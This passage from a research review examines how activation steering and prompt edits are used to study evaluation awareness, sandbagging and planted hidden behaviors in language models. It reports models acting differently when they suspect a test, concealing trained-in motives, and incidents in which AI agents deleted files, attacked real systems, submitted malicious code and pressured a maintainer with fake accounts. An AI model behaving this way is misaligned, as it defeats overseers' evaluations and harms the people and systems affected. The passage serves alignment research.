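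Donnelly and colleagues built a similar model that works in more settings. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The symbol therefore marks the answers where the model recognized a test, even though its reasoning rarely mentions tests.

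They compared steering, using the vector from Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs, with an extra sentence in the system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's first message). These are the percentages of answers that contained the symbol:

| Prompts | No change | Prompt says it is deployment | Prompt says it is not an evaluation | Steering toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
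| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| MMLU | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |

Steering almost eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but hardly affected it on MMLU, where the model nearly always recognized a test. One sentence worked everywhere, but another barely worked, perhaps because a model can be deployed and under evaluation at the same time.

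The table shows that steering toward deployment can leave a strong suspicion mostly intact, so a steered model that behaves well may still suspect a test. I wouldn't conclude that prompts are generally better than steering, because this model had no reason to distrust its prompt, and a model that had met many disguised tests might.

When Donnelly and colleagues used the same direction as a probe for the suspicion, just before the model began to reason, its median AUROC across four benchmarks was 0.485, no better than guessing. Their best method reached 0.717. So a direction can change a behavior without predicting which prompts will produce it.

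The symbol is also an imperfect label. The trained model mostly adds it when there are signs of an exam, such as multiple-choice questions. On harmful requests, the original Qwen model often remarked that someone was testing its limits, but the trained model rarely added the symbol.

### Steering Claude before release

*Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew increasingly aware of tests during training. Anthropic's researchers steered against this awareness as part of their assessment before the model's release, and they have continued to do so with later models.

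*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card of one of these later models. Anthropic steered the model with several vectors for evaluation awareness and with random controls. With the most effective vector, the model misbehaved more often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but less often than unsteered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

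This comparison is less reassuring than it looks because the three older models weren't steered. If they also suspected tests, their measured rates may be too low. Haiku 4.5 had often recognized the blackmail and murder scenarios as tests, so it might well have had a higher rate if steered. Steering all the models would make the comparison fairer, although a vector of the same strength might not remove the same amount of suspicion from each.

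Ivanov warns against underestimating how well models recognize tests without mentioning them. As evidence, Ivanov quotes a passage from the same card, in which Anthropic looked for unstated awareness with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the blackmail scenario, the oracle indicated very high rates of unstated evaluation awareness in the unsteered model. Researchers need to know whether steering lowered the model's suspicion as well as whether it changed the behavior, but the oracle may be a weak instrument for this. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiments, an activation oracle predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.580 for the same model without the oracle training.

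Anthropic's steering vectors also don't transfer reliably to other models. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) tried nine steering strategies on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5, including four from Claude's system cards. Of those four, only a vector contrasting fiction with reality worked, and it changed harmful behavior as well as awareness of being tested.

### The book on the shelf

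The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, another open-weight model, in the blackmail scenario. In *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model* (2026), Read and colleagues included control vectors unrelated to tests or ethics. According to Zhuang and Aranguri's summary in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), these vectors can match those designed to suppress evaluation awareness.

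The following details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a news summary labeled as AI-generated, so they are less certain than the main finding. One control vector came from a pair of sentences about whether someone placed a book on the bottom or top shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector built from Hua and colleagues' prompts. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered toward the bottom shelf, but when steered toward the top shelf it blackmailed no one and often said it was in a test.

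A vector would usually count as specific if adding and subtracting it had opposite effects. The book vector met that standard without having any relevant meaning, so the standard is too weak for this scenario. The model may have been close to the boundary between blackmail and restraint, so that many vectors could push it either way. Vectors built from real sentences probably also overlap more than random vectors do with directions the model uses, which makes them stricter controls.

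The steering was also erratic and, according to Smith, its effects sometimes reversed as the strength increased. One vector made the model mention tests less often and also made it misbehave less when it didn't mention them, which isn't what we'd expect if suppressing suspicion reveals hidden misbehavior. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably found real differences between behavior in tests and elsewhere, but wanted more work before relying on those findings.

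If a single unrelated vector can have such an effect, researchers need to test many of them and check whether the effect of the evaluation-awareness vector falls outside the range the others produce. If it doesn't, the result gives little reason to explain the effect by evaluation awareness.

### Steering toward an automated grader

A related experiment changed what kind of evaluation a model expected. Researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B pairs of prompts with the same task, one with a notice that a script would check the answer and the other with a notice that a person would evaluate it. They built a vector from 270 such pairs and added it at a single layer.

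Steering toward the script also made the model more willing to let a person die in one scenario and to leak company secrets in another. In text adventure games, it made the model seek power and kill more often. Steering toward the human evaluator generally had the opposite effect. Both descriptions put the model in an evaluation, so we might have expected the vector only to make the model more careful about correctness or more eager to please.

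It is hard to see why a grading script would reward killing someone. The researchers suggest that steering moved the model into a different persona, perhaps one that treats everything as a game to exploit. On this view, the vector brings out habits that training happened to associate with automatic grading, rather than giving the model information it uses to work out how to act.

Someone else then repeated part of the experiment with a random vector of the same length as a control. These are the rates of misbehavior when steering at a strength of 0.3 in each direction:

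| Vector | Letting someone die (− / +) | Leaking secrets (− / +) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% |

In the first scenario, the grader vector produced a difference of 70 points and the random vector 18. In the second, the differences were 58 and 46. A researcher who tested only the second scenario could easily have mistaken a generic disturbance for an effect of beliefs about grading. This was a quick check with one random vector, fewer tasks and different wording, but the random effect is large enough to take seriously.

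The original researchers also tested which half of their contrast caused the misbehavior. They built another vector by contrasting prompts that had a notice about a human evaluator with prompts that had no notice. Steering away from the human evaluator didn't increase misbehavior in the scenarios about killing and leaking, so the misbehavior seems to have come from adding the script rather than removing the human. Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs have the same ambiguity, because their vector removes an AI evaluator and adds a real user at once.

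### A belief, the talk about it, or a direct push

If steering toward deployment makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, the model may have stopped suspecting a test, as the researcher hopes. But it may still suspect one and have only stopped writing about it in its reasoning, and that change in the reasoning changed its answer. Or the steering vector may overlap with a direction that controls refusal, in which case the model would refuse less whether or not it suspected a test.

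In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences in which a model mentions a test and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed those neurons at their average values in the rest of the reasoning. Across the models and benchmarks they tried, between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses originally mentioned a test, and fixing 5,000 neurons cut that share to at most 1.4%. Refusals also fell in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model.

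To isolate the direct push, they repeated the intervention while protecting the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had ablated refusal by removing each activation's component along that direction. Feng and colleagues instead removed this component from the change that their intervention made to each layer's output, so the intervention left the refusal component of that output as it was. Any difference in refusal between the two versions must come from the part of the change along the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues ran both versions, and the unaltered model, on the same 440 harmful requests, and divided up the fall in refusals:

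| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses that had mentioned a test | 4–10% |
| Direct push along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Everything else, including weaker unstated suspicion | 39–47% |

Out of a fall of 10 percentage points, then, at most one point would come from the model no longer mentioning tests, and about five from the direct push. The remaining four or five could reflect a change of belief, though some of those may come from other side effects.

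The belief's share could be even smaller. Feng and colleagues protected one refusal direction per layer, but Joad and colleagues found that removing a single direction often leaves most refusals in place. If refusal also uses other directions, some of the direct effect on refusal would be counted under "everything else." The estimate comes from one model and concerns neurons, so the effect of a standard steering vector may divide differently.

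Two of their other results support the idea that the model's mentions of tests have little effect on its refusals. On requests where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered them to 54.5%. On another benchmark, fixing only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of tests but left refusals almost unchanged.

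The researchers also tried to measure the model's belief with a probe. Before the model started to reason, the probe's score for "testing" fell by 1.98 under the intervention and by 1.07 when they held random neurons fixed, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the intervention.

Heidari and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, a probe at the best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But the probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

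Steering the models toward evaluation along this direction raised their average score for mentioning a test in their responses by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering toward deployment didn't consistently lower the score, but at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered responses already scored 0, so it had little room to fall.

A model's awareness of being tested can affect its behavior even when the model doesn't mention it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* split the steering direction in a specially trained model into a part for recognizing the situation and a part for choosing an action. Steering with the recognition part made the model act more as it did in tests, without a matching increase in how often it mentioned them. In further experiments, the model's remarks about being tested also reinforced the behavior.

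The same study found a new vector for Kimi-K2.5 that could raise or lower its awareness of being tested, and harmful behavior decreased at every steering strength. If suspicion had been holding back harmful behavior, steering away from suspicion should have increased it. The decrease is compatible with two explanations. Suspicion may not have been holding back harmful behavior in those scenarios, or the vector may also have reduced harm directly and masked an increase that would otherwise have appeared.

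### What does the model think the test is for?

Steering may have more than one kind of evaluation awareness to remove. Zhuang and Aranguri ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they made the model mention tests especially often. The model refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities, such as following complicated instructions, and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

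Steering with Hua and colleagues' vector changed the mixture. Among responses that mentioned a test, these were the shares of each kind:

| What the model thought the test was for | Steering toward deployment | No steering | Steering toward evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities only | 18.7% | 28.9% | 57.0% |
| Safety only | 37.7% | 43.9% | 19.4% |
| Both | 1.7% | 8.7% | 19.3% |
| Unspecified | 41.9% | 18.5% | 4.3% |

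Two interventions could each halve the rate at which a model mentions tests but have quite different effects on refusal, depending on which kind of suspicion remained. Steering also affects which responses mention a test, so the table doesn't show that it changed whether the model suspected one within a given response.

Zhuang and Aranguri tried to show that the model's view of the test's purpose causes the difference. They inserted sentences into its reasoning, such as a remark about testing its ability to refuse. By their count, ten of eleven insertions had the effect they predicted, but the paper contradicts itself about which kind made the model comply more. The association in the unsteered model is clearer. It also fits Smith's account of the GLM-5 experiments, where in preliminary results vectors that changed the test's apparent purpose seemed at least as effective as vectors against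 test awareness.

### A direction that detects tests but not underperformance

A model that suspects it is being tested might also hide its abilities by deliberately answering questions wrong, which is called sandbagging. If the suspicion causes the sandbagging, steering the suspicion away should bring the right answers back.

An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B found no sign that steering could reveal how the model acts when it does not suspect a test. The researcher built a direction from prompts that differed only in a short phrase about evaluation or deployment, and controlled for their format. The direction distinguished new wordings of the two situations with an AUROC of about 0.81. But steering along it from one extreme to the other changed accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of random directions (p = 0.20). The direction also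 did not predict which questions the model would get wrong on purpose.

The results depended on the choice of layer. At layer 24, the direction separated the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on new wordings was only 0.64. Steering there changed accuracy by 11.3 points, opposite to the expected change, and random vectors had the same effect. A researcher who chose the layer by its score on the original prompts would have reported a large effect unrelated to evaluation awareness.

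This experiment doesn't show that suspicion never causes sandbagging. The steering was gentle and barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. More importantly, a prompt told the model to underperform, so making it less suspicious of a test wouldn't necessarily remove its reason to answer wrongly. A better experiment would use a model that had learned by itself to underperform in tests, and Hua and colleagues' type hints are closer to that.

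### Changing the facts instead

Researchers can also change what the prompt tells the model without changing its activations. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), UK AISI replayed the scenario with altered facts. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

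A replay with new facts avoids most of the problems with steering because it leaves the network unaltered. The model's behavior therefore comes from mechanisms it really uses, whereas a steered model is almost certainly in a state that no prompt produces. But a replay can't guarantee that the model believes the new facts. Claude Mythos 5 may have taken the statement about a real person as part of the exercise, or it may have believed it and attacked anyway. Steering can force a change in the activations, but the researcher can't be sure that only the belief changed.

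Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and more often stated that they were in a test. They may have become safer, or better at recognizing the scenario. Steering could help distinguish these explanations if researchers compared the effect of the evaluation-awareness vector with the effects of many unrelated vectors. If only the evaluation-awareness vector increased attacks, that would suggest the models had attacked less because they suspected a test. If the attack rate stayed low, researchers would also need evidence that the suspicion was gone before concluding that the models had become safer, since steering can fail to remove it.

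Another option is to make the test environment more realistic, so that there is less suspicion to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The models couldn't reliably distinguish the simulation from deployment. Building such settings takes more work than computing a steering vector, and a model that fails to identify a test when asked might still react to some feature of it.

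Suspicion of a test can make a model behave worse, although these methods usually assume that it makes a model behave better. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic reproduced this behavior in simulated environments and acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't warned of misalignment this severe. In a case like this, a model less convinced that it was in a test might have stopped, so steering it toward believing it is deployed could lower the rate of misbehavior. A researcher who expected only an increase would then wrongly conclude that suspicion had not affected safety.

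## Do interventions reveal anything that more behavioral testing would miss?

Researchers who build steering vectors could spend the same time and computing power on running more prompts. They can compare the two approaches by giving several investigators the same model and question, and letting only some of them use the model's internals. In the few such comparisons so far, investigators with good prompts have usually done at least as well as those with access to internals. But many of the tools that used internals only read activations, so those results are weak evidence about interventions.

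### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviors that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have an investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behavior.
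3. Let the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In 26 of 30 responses explaining a piece of code, Gemma-3-27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The function's parameters were called "max" and "min". After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused the mistake. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars and needs no access to the model's internals.

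Karvonen and colleagues then used the edits to test interpretability tools. A predictor saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In the true cases the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and in the false cases by at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. One tool was an activation oracle, another was a sparse autoencoder with labeled features, and the last was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

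| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. Results were similar for another target model and for different numbers of tool calls.

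Reading an activation is on the association rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, but the predictors had to answer a question about an intervention. The natural-language descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name occurred in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. In fact Gemma had copied the default, and changing it ended the behavior.

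Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictors steer or patch. The correct answers came from running edited prompts, and a predictor that could intervene could approximate that experiment instead of predicting its result. The study therefore shows no gain from reading activations, but it didn't test interventions.

The ground truth was itself behavioral, and filters kept only behaviors with a concrete cause that a single edit could isolate, which are the cases where prompting works best. There may be no clean edit for testing whether a model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested influenced its answer. In a post about the paper, Karvonen and colleagues recommend that researchers verify causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations, and treat readings of activations as only suggestive until then.

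### Finding planted behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) included interventions. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to admit to the behavior.

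An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write 25,000 tokens while examining a model, and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool available besides ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with many prompts | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
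| User sampling with many prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with many prompts | The model continues a reply whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds an honesty vector at every token | 22.3% |

The three best tools are behavioral tests, since they vary only the text that the model receives. They succeeded because a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts. Without the helper model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

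Honesty steering hurt performance because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The five tools that used internals, including two kinds of steering, did best on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone.

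On one model with a planted skepticism toward AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but 15 with prefilling or text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model to develop the tools, so these results may overstate how well all of them work.

### Steering a model to confess

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a different honesty vector in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They built it from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. The model answered each scenario twice, once instructed to be truthful and once instructed to deflect. A classifier trained on the two sets of activations gave a direction v̂ and a boundary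 m between honest and dishonest answers.

AuditBench's tool pushes every token equally. Herbster and colleagues alter a token only if its activation h falls on the dishonest side:

ρ = h · v̂

h′ = h + (s − ρ)·v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Here s is a value typical of honest answers. If m is 2 and s is 5, a token at 1 moves to 5, and a token at 3 stays where it is. In another version, the token moves to its mirror image across the boundary m, so a token at 1 moves to 3.

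On the AuditBench models that had learned their hidden behaviors from documents, investigators found 83% to 91% of the behaviors with this steering, 42% to 44% without steering, and 35% to 39% with AuditBench's own honesty vector. This steering roughly doubled the discovery rate even though its vector came from a model without any planted behavior.

Chat is a weak baseline, however. On the same kinds of model, text completion with many prompts reached 86.6% after the milder training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Small differences mean little because the results come from separate experiments, but steering seems to have roughly matched the best behavioral tool. Herbster and colleagues didn't test models that had learned from example conversations, where AuditBench's prompting tools helped much less. Success with steering on those models would be more informative.

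Two tools that each find 85% of behaviors will together find about 98% if their misses are independent, but only 85% if they miss the same behaviors. In AuditBench, the better tool depended on the behavior. Agents that could read reports from Petri, an automated tester, did worse overall than agents with chat alone, but they identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat. For models with strong concern for animal welfare, chat succeeded in 60 runs and the reports in 37. Researchers should therefore measure how much steering adds to the best behavioral tools, as well as how well it does alone.

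Behavioral methods are also improving. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used distillation to train student models to imitate 14 AuditBench models. An auditor that hadn't been told the hidden behavior described it at least partly correctly in 78% of attempts after reading three of a student's answers, compared with 38% after reading three of the original model's answers. The gap narrowed when the auditor read more answers. The 78% may be too high, because the researchers used the true behavior to choose which version of each student to test.

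### Reading a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report a gain from reading activations. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two models. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Researchers train them together to minimize

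‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This rewards text that preserves information about the activation, but the formula doesn't require the text to be true. The descriptions often invent details, such as quotations that never appeared in the prompt.

The researchers tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An auditor succeeded by discovering that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

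Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the model's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. When auditors could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that auditors found. It mainly helped them connect those behaviors to a common motive. An auditor who only talks to the model can find the odd behaviors, but has to get the model to reveal a motive it was trained to conceal.

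Tools that read activations do better on planted behaviors than on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because narrow training leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In a natural case such as the misread function, the cause is already in the prompt.

Researchers can also intervene by editing a description of an activation. In one experiment, the system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered with the difference at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect.

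A behavioral test had already shown that the reward line caused the model to give even numbers, because it always gave odd ones without that line. The steering also showed that information about the reward is present at that token and influences the choice. However, the model's behavior in this setting is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The autoencoder may be less necessary for coming up with hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviors from the autoencoder paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked each model to guess the cause. For every behavior, at least 60% of attempts included the published cause among the first three guesses. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if good guesses come this easily, researchers need to get better at deciding between hypotheses. They still consider producing hypotheses valuable in other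 tasks, such as finding a planted behavior. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents could easily check a hypothesis but struggled to think of the right one. An AuditBench investigator doesn't know which behavior to look for, whereas Karvonen and colleagues start with a known behavior and look for its cause. Interventions seem better suited to finding the cause of a known behavior, where researchers already have hypotheses to test.

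### Calm before a destructive action

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked a result from steering against the model's ordinary behavior. An earlier version of the model sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue them while steering it with vectors for personality traits and emotions. They built the emotion vectors from stories about characters who feel those emotions.

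Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect. Anthropic's researchers were somewhat surprised by the effect of positive emotions.

They then compared otherwise similar transcripts without steering, looking at the model's activations just before it took a destructive action and just before it paused to think. Before destructive actions, the vectors for positive emotions were more active on average, and those for negative emotions and careful traits were less active.

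The model therefore already varies along these directions in ordinary use, and in the way the steering results predict. This makes it less likely that steering worked only by pushing the model into states it never enters. The ordinary transcripts alone couldn't show that calm causes haste, because a third factor, such as a task that is going well, might produce both. Steering addresses that problem because the researchers set the emotion.

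The evidence still has gaps. The researchers tried many vectors and reported the groups with reliable effects. They also measured each effect as the difference between adding and subtracting a vector, and the unrelated vector about a book on a shelf could show an effect by that measure too. But whole groups of related vectors changed behavior the same way, which is harder to explain by chance.

Researchers could in principle have found the same thing with more behavioral testing, by writing calm or tense conversations and counting the destructive actions that followed. But they would first have needed a reason to try this, and the steering results provided one. If prompts had the same effect, the finding would no longer depend on altered activations.

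### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison between interventions and behavioral testing needs to give both the same total budget. AuditBench gave every agent 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output. Training a natural-language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, and the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. The same money would pay for many CHIVE investigations.

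Running more prompts won't always help, because some behaviors are rare. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, then 1,000 random prompts will miss the behavior about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000 prompts. Honesty steering might get the model to describe the behavior even if no one has found the trigger, so a comparison that includes rare behaviors would test interventions where they could help most.

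Researchers also have to test on behaviors they didn't use to develop their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned theirs on 6 of the 14 behaviors, and their published success rates include those six. Testing natural behaviors as well as planted ones would help, since planted behaviors may be unusually easy to read from activations.

Comparing interventions with behavioral testing requires models that actually have the behaviors investigators are looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. An investigator who fails on one of the other six may fail because the model barely has the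 behavior.

Some of the models should have no hidden behavior, so that false positives count against a tool. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, the auditor examined an unmodified Llama model under two prompts and correctly concluded only about half the time that it had no hidden behavior.

The hardest requirement to meet is that neither team can simply sample the outcome. If the question is how a model responds to an edited prompt, the behavioral team can run that prompt, and the interventions team can do the equivalent by copying the activations from that run into the original one.

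Researchers could get around this by using Hua and colleagues' model with the Python type hints, because its behavior in deployment is already known. They could give both teams only prompts containing the cue that marks a test, and ask them to predict what the model does without the cue. The behavioral team could vary everything else in the prompt. The other team could steer the model with vectors built from unrelated text, but not with activations from runs without the cue. As in real safety tests, neither team could see the answer before predicting it.

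If the steering team made better predictions, it would have learned something that the behavioral team couldn't learn under the same rules. Greenblatt argues that decision-makers are unlikely to act on evidence that isn't at least partly behavioral, so the steering team might still have to find a prompt that demonstrates the behavior.
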